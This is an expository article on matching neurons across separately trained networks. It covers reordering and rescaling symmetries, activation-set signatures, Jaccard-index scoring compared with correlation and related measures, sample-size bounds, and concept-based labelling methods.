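# Matching neurons across neural networks by the overlap of the inputs that activate them

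## Why is it hard to tell which neuron in one network corresponds to which in another?

Matching neurons across neural networks means finding the neuron in one trained network that does the same job as a given neuron in another. Researchers do this to find out whether separately trained networks have learned the same things, and for practical purposes such as combining two networks into one. The obvious method, looking for neurons whose stored numbers agree, can fail even when the two networks compute exactly the same function.

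### A network small enough to write out

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds the products and another number, the *bias*, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The result is the neuron's *activation*. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. A *layer* is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs. Their activations become the inputs of the next layer, and the weights that the next layer applies to a neuron's activation are that neuron's *outgoing* weights.

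Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on example data. This process doesn't tie any function to a particular position in the layer, so the function each neuron learns depends on the random starting weights.

A toy task shows what follows. The network gets two inputs, each −1 or +1, and should output a positive number if they differ and a negative number if they are the same (the XOR problem). Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons on it, each from its own random start. One type of solution that came out, scaled up here to whole numbers, is

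$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2+2),\qquad \text{output}=2A-B+1.$$

On the inputs (−1,−1), (+1,−1), (−1,+1) and (+1,+1), neuron A gives 0, 0, 2, 0 and neuron B gives 2, 0, 4, 2. The outputs are −1, 1, 1, −1, as the task requires.

### Reordering and rescaling

If B is stored first and A second, and each neuron keeps its own weights, bias and outgoing weight, the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order, so the output does not change. A layer of M neurons has M! such orderings (M × (M−1) × … × 1). *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers with 96 units in the first layer, which can be ordered in about 10<sup>150</sup> ways. Each further hidden layer multiplies the count by the factorial of its number of neurons.

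ReLU allows a second change. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave the network's function as it was. Every neuron has its own c. Here is the XOR network next to a copy in which the two neurons have changed places and B has c = 0.1:

| Network and position | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight | Activations on the four inputs |
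|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first (A) | −1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Original, second (B) | −1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 2, 0, 4, 2 |
| Copy, first (B × 0.1) | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | −10 | 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Copy, second (A) | −1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |

Matching neurons by position pairs each one with the wrong neuron. Matching them by nearest weights also fails for B. Measured over incoming weights and bias, the shrunken B is about 1.3 from A and 2.2 from the original B, so it gets matched to A.

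The scale is easy to remove. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) divides each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its weight vector and multiplies the outgoing weights by the same number. Order is harder to deal with. Sorting the neurons by bias, for example, is unreliable because two neurons with nearly equal biases can trade places after a tiny change in the parameters. Deeper layers add a difficulty that doesn't show up in the toy network. A neuron's incoming weights are listed in the order of the neurons in the previous layer, so comparing them entry by entry is meaningless until that layer has been matched too.

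Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the network's output unchanged for any activation function, provided the whole layer uses the same one. Rescaling works for ReLU and its close relatives but fails for smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, as Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) point out in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. For a tanh neuron, one can instead flip the sign of all its incoming and outgoing weights. Deng and colleagues also proved that for ReLU networks, any quasianalytic map of the whole parameter space that preserves the network's function is a combination of reordering and rescaling. Quasianalytic roughly means that the map's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere.

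Some networks can also be changed in other ways without changing the function they compute. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies these extra symmetries, and its results suggest that they become more likely as networks get deeper. Duplicating a neuron is a simple example. If we replace B with two identical neurons whose outgoing weights are −0.5 each, the new three-neuron network computes the same function, but the original B now has two equally good counterparts.

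Some parts of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no natural neurons. The attention mechanism, which moves information between words, compares "query" and "key" vectors. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that one can mix the coordinates of the queries by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the keys. A single coordinate therefore has no fixed meaning to match. Neuron matching belongs in layers where an activation function acts on each unit separately, because this singles out individual units.

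### Separate training gives more than disguised copies

If separately trained networks differed only by order and scale, the problem would be a puzzle with a guaranteed answer. They don't. Of the 1,000 XOR networks, 296 reached the target error. Theiss and colleagues then compared them in a way that ignores scale and takes the better of the two possible orderings, and six types of solution remained, the commonest with 88 networks and the rarest with 25. Another of the six keeps neuron A but combines it with a different partner:

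$$C=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{output}=A+C-1.$$

This network gives the same four answers. Its neuron A has a perfect counterpart in the earlier network. C is active only on (+1,−1), the one input where B outputs zero, and no reordering or rescaling turns B into C. So a matching method has to find the counterparts that exist without pairing neurons that don't correspond.

Equal performance does not show which neurons correspond. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different random weights, and all four reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. These similar results led them to ask whether the networks had learned the same internal units or different ones that worked equally well.

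### Features, and neurons that carry several

Most people who match neurons care more about *features* than about the neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French", an example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition and count something as a feature only if its activation both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model handles that concept.

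Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several features that look unrelated, so matching neurons is not the same as matching features. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of d neurons can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap and single neurons respond to several features. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues note that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they are rotated away from the neuron axes. Even a network with random, untrained weights can contain polysemantic neurons, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

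Two networks may represent the same features but combine them differently in individual neurons. A neuron whose combination is found only in its own network then has no good match in the other, even though both networks represent every feature in it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) builds this reasoning into a mathematical model of which neurons should recur across networks.

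One response is to change the unit of comparison. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list of numbers z and then reconstructs h from z. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\|h-D(z)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where D is the part that does the reconstruction. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction. The second, with a strength set by λ, pushes most entries of z to zero on any given input. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and the hope is that a latent corresponds to a single feature more often than a neuron does. Latents also come in an arbitrary order, so comparing two autoencoders raises the correspondence problem again.

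### What a matching is good for

*Universality* is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks converge on similar algorithms and recurring patterns of computation, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. The strong version has less support so far. Testing it on individual neurons requires a rule for choosing which neurons to compare across networks, and the result can depend on that rule.

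This difficulty matters in practice because explaining even one neuron takes work. A reliable matching would let researchers carry the explanation over to the next model, or at least check it there, instead of starting again. Researchers also need matching within a single training run. They save copies of a network as it trains, called checkpoints, and a feature found at one checkpoint isn't automatically matched to a feature at another. Barez and colleagues add that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, so a network that keeps a skill may no longer use the same neurons to produce it.

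The need for matching is clearest when networks are merged. Suppose the original XOR network is averaged, position by position, with a copy in which A and B are swapped. Both neurons of the merged network have incoming weights −1 and 1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 0.5. On the four inputs it outputs 2, 1, 4, 2, whereas the two original networks both output −1, 1, 1, −1. The merged network therefore gets half of the cases wrong, even though the networks it was made from compute the same function. Li and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that matching neurons first might help when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them, and Deng and colleagues list a family of later merging methods that align neurons before averaging.

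Kutomanov also proposes using neuron matching to detect whether someone has copied a model and then rescaled or lightly retrained the copy to hide its origin.

### Comparing neurons by what they do

As the last column of the table above shows, the shrunken B's activations rise and fall on the same inputs as the original B's, even though its weights differ. Reordering moves a neuron to another position without changing its activations, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same positive number. Neurons can therefore be matched by comparing their responses to shared inputs, as long as the measure isn't affected by scale. Li and colleagues used correlation for this reason, and so do Dravid and colleagues. A simpler option is to record only whether the neuron is active, which rescaling doesn't change.

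Kutomanov's version of the procedure runs a fixed sample of inputs through both networks and records each neuron's *activation set*, the inputs on which it is active. It then scores every pair of neurons, one from each network, by the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A matching rule turns these scores into pairs. In the XOR example, B and its shrunken copy are active on the same three inputs and score 3/3 = 1, while A and the shrunken B share one input out of three and score 1/3. The overlap picks the right partner for B, whereas the distance between weights had picked A.

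## How is a neuron described by the inputs that activate it?

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and bias b is active when w·x + b > 0 and outputs zero otherwise. Here w·x is the sum of the inputs x, each multiplied by its weight. Kutomanov calls the set of all x that activate the neuron its *activation region*. With two inputs, this region is everything on one side of a straight line. With more inputs, it is a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The weights determine the tilt of the boundary, and the bias shifts it.

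Kutomanov compares two regions using a finite sample of points, because computing the exact volume they share inside a box of plausible inputs is infeasible when there are many inputs. The points inside a neuron's region form its activation set, and its activation signature is the same information written as a string of ones and zeros. On the four XOR inputs, in the order used above, neuron A has the signature 0010 and neuron B has 1011.

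The signature doesn't depend on the neuron's scale, because multiplying w and b by a positive number doesn't change the sign of w·x + b. Kutomanov's rescaling of the weight vectors to length 1 is therefore unnecessary for this step, but it is useful for other purposes, such as plotting the boundaries, because the bias then gives the boundary's distance from the origin.

The signatures of a layer's neurons form a table with one row per neuron and one column per input. Matching compares rows from two networks. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses the same index to compare columns within one network, to test whether inputs from the same group activate similar sets of neurons.

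A neuron that never fires on the sample has a row of zeros, and one that always fires has a row of ones, so neither can be told apart from others of its kind. Kutomanov excludes both from matching. A silent neuron may still fire on inputs outside the sample. Kutomanov treats a large share of silent neurons, above 10 to 40%, as a possible sign of faulty training or an unrepresentative sample.

### Deeper layers

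A neuron's half-space lies in its layer's input space. The first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which can be the same for two networks. A deeper layer receives the activations of the layer below, which differ between the two networks.

The two XOR solutions described earlier show the problem. We can treat each output as a neuron that is active when its value is positive, which means 2A − B + 1 > 0 in the first network and A + C − 1 > 0 in the second. Both conditions define half-planes, but the first uses the coordinates A and B and the second uses A and C. If we feed the vector (0, 2) to both output neurons, the first gives −1 and the second gives +1, so they seem to respond differently. But the vector represents different inputs in the two networks. It comes from (−1,−1) or (+1,+1) in the first and from (+1,−1) in the second.

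The remedy is to run the same sample of network inputs through both networks and record which neurons at the chosen depth fire on each input. In both XOR networks, the output is positive exactly where x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1, so the two output neurons have identical activation regions after all. This region consists of two separate pieces with a diagonal band between them, rather than a single half-space. Deeper ReLU neurons can have regions made up of many flat-sided pieces, but the signature works the same way.

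Kutomanov defines the sample in the layer's own input space rather than the network's. This made no difference in the paper's only experiment, because the networks had a single hidden layer, but it matters when comparing deeper layers of separately trained networks.

### When does a neuron count as active?

For ReLU, zero is the natural threshold, since a neuron at zero contributes nothing to the next layer. Other activation functions have no such clear point. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, dips slightly below zero for negative sums. The sigmoid is positive everywhere. The main rules in use therefore behave differently:

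| An input counts if the activation is | Effect with smooth activation functions | Strong negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Same set as ReLU for GELU; every input for a sigmoid | Left out |
| Above a small threshold in absolute value | Most inputs count | Included |
| At least a set share of the neuron's maximum | Drops weak GELU activations; a sigmoid can count even when its sum is negative | Left out |
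| In the neuron's top quantile | Works for any function | Left out, unless the neuron is almost never positive |
| Among the k strongest | Same as the quantile rule, with a fixed number of inputs | Same as the quantile rule |

Whether to include negative activations depends on whether the next layer uses them. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* includes them by taking the absolute value. *Beyond Scalars* (2024), which compares concepts across vision transformers, clips negative scores to zero for concepts that are directions in a layer, arguing that a concept is not active when a vector points away from it. The absolute value is clearly better for tanh neurons. The sign flip that preserves a tanh network's function makes every positive activation negative, so if only activations above zero counted, a neuron and its flipped copy would share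 no inputs.

A fixed threshold other than zero brings back the problem of scale. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, when they looked for related SAE latents in neighbouring layers of the language model GPT-2 small. The largest activation varied so much between latents that one latent might never reach a threshold that another almost always exceeded. They counted a latent as active when it reached 20% of its own maximum over 17.5 million *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Positive rescaling doesn't change which inputs count under this rule, but a single extreme input can. For example, neuron B has activations 2, 0, 4 and 2, so its threshold is 0.8 and three inputs count. Adding an input with activation 25 to the sample would raise the threshold to 5, and those three inputs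 would no longer count.

The quantile and top-k rules use only the ranking of the inputs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) took the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. Every neuron then gets a set of about the same size, which makes the sets easy to compare but discards how often the neuron fires. In the XOR network, the top quarter of the sample is the single input (−1,+1) for both A and B, so the two neurons would score 1, although their full activation sets score only 1/3.

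The cut-off can also change what a neuron seems to be about. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for labelling neurons in image networks with words, produced labels that fitted the 0.1% of images that activated each neuron most strongly. Images drawn from the top 1% and 5% tended to show concepts only slightly related to the label, so a neuron's strongest examples can be misleading. Labels for simple properties such as colours fitted these wider ranges better. This is partly because the image collection had few pictures of each complex concept, so even if a neuron detected one perfectly, its top 5% would include pictures of other things.

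### Images, patches or tokens

A convolutional network applies each neuron at many positions in an image, so one image gives a grid of activations. The grid can be reduced to a single number, such as its average or largest value, so that each image counts as one input. In 2015, Li and colleagues instead kept every position when they correlated neurons. With 5,000 images and 55 × 55 positions in the first layer, they had about 15 million values for each neuron in that layer. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) also correlated activations across positions in its search for neurons common to a collection of image models.

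Whether we count images or positions affects how much overlap we find. A neuron that responds to wheels and one that responds to windscreens will both fire on most pictures of cars, so they overlap heavily when counted by image but hardly when counted by position. Counting by image also requires a stricter threshold, because a neuron that is active at only 1% of positions may still be active somewhere in almost every image. We then learn nothing from its activation set.

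Counting positions also has drawbacks. Neighbouring positions cover nearly the same part of the image, so 15 million positions carry much less information than 15 million separate images would. Tokens from the same document are related in a similar way. The units also have to line up between the networks. Grids of different sizes need resizing first, and two language models that split text into different tokens need a coarser shared unit, such as the word. Balcells and colleagues avoided this alignment problem because they compared layers of a single model.

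*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) chooses image patches separately for each neuron. It takes the images that activate the neuron most, crops each to the region with the strongest response, and clusters the patches. It treats each cluster as one typical response pattern, which suits neurons that respond to several things. The method doesn't give two neurons a common list of inputs, so the patches alone aren't enough to compute a Jaccard index between them.

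### Which inputs to use

The same two neurons can look similar or different depending on the sample. Neurons A and B have a Jaccard index of 1/3 on the four XOR inputs. On points spread evenly over the square from −1 to +1, A is active on half and B on all but one corner point, so the index is 1/2. Kutomanov's procedure might discard B as always active. On the square from −10 to +10, the index rises to 0.84 because the boundaries of A and B are parallel lines a fixed distance apart, and a smaller share of the larger square lies between them.

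Kutomanov's experiment used the last of these squares, with 16,000 points chosen by *Latin hypercube sampling*. This method divides the range of each input into as many slices as there are points and puts one point in each slice. The networks learned to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse that covers about 9% of the square, so over 90% of each signature records what the neuron does outside the ellipse.

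Spread-out points cover regions that a dataset might miss. Real data shows how neurons behave on inputs the network will receive in use, but it includes the dataset's gaps and near-duplicates. Kutomanov recommends real data for questions about practical behaviour, spread-out points for questions about the network in general, and both for a thorough analysis. Spread-out points are a weak choice for photographs or text. Random pixel values look like noise, and two neurons that respond similarly to noise may respond differently to photographs.

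A generative model can supply new inputs that still look realistic. *Rosetta Neurons* compares an image generator with an image classifier by feeding random noise to the generator and passing the resulting pictures to the classifier, so both networks have activations for the same images. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (2019) searches for images that put a neuron's activation within a chosen range. The method can also constrain two neurons at once, even in different layers, to generate images that activate both. In one example, these images all had a face in the middle. Such images help show what two neurons have in common, but they can't be used to measure how much the neurons overlap, because the search only looks for inputs that activate both.

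### How many inputs are enough?

Kutomanov derives a sample size from statistical learning theory. For a layer of M neurons with d inputs each, the required number of points N satisfies

$$N\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left[(d+1)\ln\frac{2eN}{d+1}+\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}\right].$$

Here ε is the permitted error in each neuron's estimated firing frequency (the share of inputs on which it is active), and δ is the permitted chance that any of the M estimates is off by more than ε. N appears on both sides of the formula, so solving for it takes repeated substitution. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 15,823 points for 32 neurons with 2 inputs and about 2.05 million for 2,048 neurons with 512 inputs.

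The large number comes from the term with d + 1, where d + 1 is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension* of half-spaces, the largest number of points that half-spaces can divide into two groups in every possible way. With this term, the guarantee holds for every half-space at once, even one chosen after looking at the sample. But if the networks are already trained when the sample is drawn, the guarantee only has to cover M particular regions.

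For a single fixed region and N independently drawn inputs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error above ε to 2exp(−2Nε²). The chance that at least one of M neurons misses is at most M times as large (the *union bound*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln(409{,}600)}{0.005}\approx 2{,}600$$

for the layer with 2,048 neurons, roughly 800 times fewer than Kutomanov's figure. The number of inputs per neuron no longer matters, and neither does the shape of the regions, so the result also holds in deeper layers.

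The smaller bound does not strictly apply to Kutomanov's experiment. The two networks were trained on 80% of the 16,000 points later used to compute the signatures, so the neurons were not fixed before the points were drawn. Both bounds also assume that points are drawn independently, which is not true of Latin hypercube sampling.

More importantly, both bounds concern firing frequency, not overlap. A guarantee of accuracy to within five percentage points is useless for a neuron that fires on one input in 10,000. About three times out of four, a sample of 2,600 inputs would include none that activate the neuron, and the resulting estimate of zero would still satisfy the guarantee.

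The Jaccard index of two neurons is the share of inputs on which both fire, among those on which at least one fires. The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends on how many sampled inputs activate at least one of the two, and we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to those inputs alone. To estimate the index within 0.05 for every pair between two layers of 2,048 neurons, at 99% confidence, we need about 4,100 such inputs per pair. If at least one neuron of a pair fires on one input in a thousand, the sample must contain about 4.1 million inputs. Pairs that fire less often need proportionally more.

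SAE latents often fire that rarely. Balcells and colleagues counted how often each latent in layer 4 of GPT-2 small fired together with each latent in layer 5. Each layer has 24,576 latents, which makes about 600 million pairs. In 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the pairs fired together ten times or fewer, and in 10 million tokens, 86% still did. Most of these pairs are presumably unrelated and would seldom fire together in any sample. But if two related latents rarely fire together, their score depends on a handful of joint firings and could be an accident.

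They chose 10 million tokens after comparing the correlations with those from a run on 100 million and finding an average difference of only 0.00019. This suggests that most pairs are estimated well, but most similarities are close to zero in either run, so a few thousand badly estimated rare pairs would barely change the average.

### Named concepts in place of raw inputs

A string of a million ones and zeros is hard to read, and it is only meaningful when compared with another string from the same sample. Bau and colleagues instead described neurons by concepts that people had already labelled. Their dataset, Broden, marks where more than a thousand concepts appear in its images, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

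For each neuron, the method finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It then enlarges the neuron's activation grid to the image's size and marks the pixels above that level. The score for a concept is the Jaccard index of the neuron's marked area and the concept's labelled area, with pixels counted over the whole dataset. Computer vision researchers call this index *intersection over union* (IoU). A neuron with a score above 0.04 counts as a detector, and its label is the concept with the highest score. Two neurons in different networks correspond if they get the same label.

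A threshold of 0.04 looks very low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples shown score at most 0.30, and that only a small fraction of neurons pass 0.04 in the network with the most detectors. The 0.5% rule partly explains these low scores. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a neuron marks only about 0.5%, the score can't go much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel belongs to the concept. A neuron with a low score could therefore fire only on the concept, or it could equally respond to a small part of it, and the label doesn't distinguish the two. The paper also notes that the score doesn't show whether the network needs the neuron to handle the concept, which a follow-up study examined.

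Human judgments give the labels some independent support. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels of neurons that human raters had already found interpretable. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of those written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because Broden had too few suitable colours and textures.

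Another test helps show whether single neurons are worth describing. The researchers randomly rotated the fifth layer's activations, which mixes the neurons without losing information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so concepts in that layer line up with individual neurons much more than with arbitrary mixtures of them.

A neuron that responds to something outside the concept vocabulary gets a poor score or a misleading label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) widens the vocabulary by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one neuron, "auditorium" scored 0.094, "auditorium or indoor movie theater or indoor theater stage" scored 0.177, and a ten-term formula scored 0.230. Longer formulas don't always help much, since another neuron's score rose only from 0.075 to 0.107 with ten terms.

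Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used no hand-labelled images in *CAN* (Concept-Aligned Neurons). Their tool uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to score how well each word fits each image. It then uses the *CLIP-Dissect* method to measure how strongly a neuron's activations are associated with each word's scores over the same images. The measure is an estimate of mutual information, not a Jaccard index. Each neuron gets a list of scores, one per concept, and the tool places neurons with similar lists close together on a map. The networks can have different architectures and numbers of neurons. The concepts form a hierarchy, so a user can compare two networks on "animal" or on a single breed of dog.

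One comparison used two networks of the same design, one trained on artificial objects and the other on natural ones. Neurons from both appeared in an underwater region of the concept map. Those from the first network had labels such as "snorkel" and "oxygen mask", and those from the second had labels such as "anemone fish" and "sea slug". The map groups these neurons by a shared theme, although they may fire on different pictures. Comparing their activation sets over the same images could separate them.

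The labels also inherit CLIP's mistakes. Some neurons that responded to dogs were strongly associated with the names Tyson, Leo and Bailey, probably because captions in CLIP's training data included the names of pets.

Even a good label describes only some of the inputs that activate a neuron. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), a neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active on 95% of images of snowy mountains and 53% of other images. Two neurons could both fit this label and still be activated by mostly different images.

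*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) extracts concepts from the networks' own activations instead of using a fixed vocabulary. It then tests how well one network's activations predict the strength of the other network's concepts on the same images. This can reveal shared concepts that nobody has named, but someone still has to look at the images to work out what each concept is.

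## How does the Jaccard index score two sets, and how does it differ from correlation?

Suppose two networks process the same 1,000 images. Neuron u in the first network fires on 40 of them, neuron v in the second fires on 50, and both fire on 30. At least one of the two therefore fires on 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 images. If U and V are their activation sets and |U| is the number of images in U, the Jaccard index is

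$$J(U,V)=\frac{|U\cap V|}{|U\cup V|}=\frac{30}{60}=0.50.$$

The Jaccard distance is 1 − J, which is also 0.50 here. An index of 1 means the neurons fire on exactly the same images, and 0 means they never fire together.

*The wonder of the Jaccard coefficient* (Podani, 2021) traces the index to a footnote that the Swiss botanist Paul Jaccard published in 1901. Jaccard compared two alpine regions, one with 470 plant species and the other with 350. He divided the 295 species they shared by the 525 found in at least one region, which gives 0.56. Others reached the same ratio independently, including the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, who used it in 1884 to score predictions. Chemists call it Tanimoto similarity after a 1958 report.

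Jaccard also compared five regions at once and got a score of 0.30, which rose to 0.37 when he dropped one region and 0.43 when he dropped another. For a neuron that seems to recur in five networks, the score is likewise the number of inputs that activate all five versions divided by the number that activate at least one. Adding a network can only shrink the first number and enlarge the second, so a five-way score isn't comparable with a two-way score.

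### Silent neurons and the triangle inequality

If neither neuron fires on any input in the sample, the formula gives 0/0. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, sets the index to 1 in this case, so that every set has distance zero from itself. This makes sense mathematically but is awkward for matching, because 100 silent neurons in each of two layers would produce 10,000 perfect matches. Kutomanov uses the same convention but removes silent neurons before scoring.

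With this convention the Jaccard distance d is a *metric*. Among other things, it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third set W is never shorter than the direct route:

$$d(U,V)\le d(U,W)+d(W,V).$$

If the images are shuffled, the Jaccard index J is the chance that the first image to activate u is also the first to activate v. Each of the 60 images that activate u or v is equally likely to come before the other 59. If the earliest is one of the 30 shared images, it is the first for both neurons, and otherwise their first images differ. The first images therefore coincide with probability 30/60, which is J, and differ with probability 1 − J, which is the Jaccard distance. Phillips uses the probability that they coincide in lecture notes on data mining to estimate the index from random orderings.

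If neurons u and v have different first images, a third neuron w can't share its first image with both. The chance that u and v have different first images is therefore at most the chance that u and w do plus the chance that w and v do.

The triangle inequality reduces the number of comparisons needed in searches for similar sets, one of the uses that Bădică and Bădică (2026) list in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*. If u is at distance 0.1 from w, and v is at distance 0.9 from w, then u and v are at least 0.8 apart, so a program can skip comparing them.

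When matches are chained across three networks, the neurons at the two ends may overlap less than the neurons in each match. If neurons u and w have a Jaccard index of 0.9, and so do w and v, then u and v have an index of at least 0.8. But if both indices are 0.5, u and v may have no overlap. This happens, for example, when w fires on images 1 and 2, u only on image 1, and v only on image 2.

### What to do with the images that activate neither neuron

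Every image falls into one of four groups. For u and v, a = 30 images activate both neurons, b = 10 activate only u, c = 20 activate only v, and d = 940 activate neither. From here on, d means this count, not the distance. Many similarity measures combine these four counts in different ways. The table applies six of them to u and v and to two other pairs from the same sample of 1,000 images.

| Measure | Formula | Fire on 40 and 50, share 30 (u and v) | Fire on 40 and 50, share none | Fire on 25 and 100, share 25 |
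|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | a / (a+b+c) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dice | 2a / (2a+b+c) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Overlap coefficient | a / size of the smaller set | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine | a / √((a+b)(a+c)) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Phi | (ad−bc) / √((a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)) | 0.66 | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| Simple matching | (a+d) / (a+b+c+d) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.925 |

*Simple matching* is the share of images on which two neurons either both fire or both stay silent. It is useless for neurons that rarely fire, because nearly all of their agreement is joint silence. Two neurons that never fire on the same image still score 0.91, and a dead neuron would score 0.95 against v, close to the 0.97 that u gets. A zebra detector and a trombone detector are both silent on a photograph of a bridge, but that is no evidence about whether they correspond.

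The number of images that activate neither neuron, d, also depends on the sample. If we add 9,000 such images, simple matching rises from 0.97 to 0.997, although the neurons haven't changed. The Jaccard index stays at 0.50 because its formula doesn't include d.

The Jaccard index leaves out images on which both neurons are silent, which is a mistake for neurons that fire almost all the time. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, one neuron fires on 960, another fires on 950, and both are silent on 30. They both fire on 940 images, and at least one fires on 970, so J = 940/970 ≈ 0.97. But two neurons that fire this often must both fire on at least 910 images, so J couldn't be below 0.91. The informative images for such a pair are the few on which either neuron is silent, including the 30 that the index leaves out.

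*Phi* is the Pearson correlation between the two activation signatures. It treats firing and silence alike and gives 0.66 for this pair, the same as for u and v. If two neurons fire independently, their expected phi is about zero however often they fire, but their Jaccard index depends on their firing rates, as a later section shows. When firing is rare, phi is close to the cosine. Adding the 9,000 extra images raises phi only from 0.66 to 0.67.

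The *Dice* score equals 2J/(1+J), where J is the Jaccard index, so both scores always rank pairs in the same order. But one minus the Dice score is not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. In the example with two images, w has a Dice score of 0.67 with both u and v, so its distance from each is 0.33. These distances add up to 0.67, which is less than the distance of 1 between u and v.

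### Sets of unequal size

J can't exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's, because two neurons share at most all the images in the smaller set, and the union is at least as large as the larger set. For u and v, this ceiling is 40/50 = 0.8. If one neuron fires on 25 of another neuron's 100 images and on no others, J equals its ceiling of 0.25. The first neuron might respond to dalmatians and the second to all dogs.

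A pair that mostly disagrees can get the same score. Two neurons that fire on 50 images each and share 20 also have J = 20/80 = 0.25. Podani describes a way to tell such cases apart, which splits the Jaccard distance into two parts:

$$1-J=\frac{|b-c|}{a+b+c}+\frac{2\min(b,c)}{a+b+c}.$$

The first part measures the difference in size, and the second measures replacement, where each set has members that the other lacks. The distance of 0.75 comes entirely from the difference in size for the dalmatian and dog neurons, and entirely from replacement for the two neurons that fire on 50 images each.

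For matching, the two *containments* are often easier to report. The containment of u in v is the share of the images that activate u that also activate v, 30/40 = 0.75. The containment of v in u is 30/50 = 0.60. When u belongs to an earlier layer of the same network and v to the next, Balcells and colleagues call the first number *sufficiency* and the second *necessity*, and use them to look for latents that combine earlier ones.

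The other measures follow from these two numbers. The overlap coefficient is the larger containment, Dice is their harmonic mean and the cosine is their geometric mean. The Jaccard index satisfies

$$\frac{1}{J}=\frac{1}{0.75}+\frac{1}{0.60}-1=2,$$

so it can never exceed either containment. Phi is affected by unequal sizes too, if less severely. It gives the dalmatian and dog neurons 0.48, so switching to correlation doesn't remove the problem.

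The fraction of one activation set that lies inside another is misleading on its own, because every activation set lies entirely inside that of a neuron that always fires. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires on the dogs and the cat. All three pictures that activate it show animals, so the fraction of activating pictures that fit the label is 1 for "animal" as well as for "pet". Both dog pictures activate it, so the fraction of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron is 1 for "dog" as well as for "pet". The Jaccard index is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

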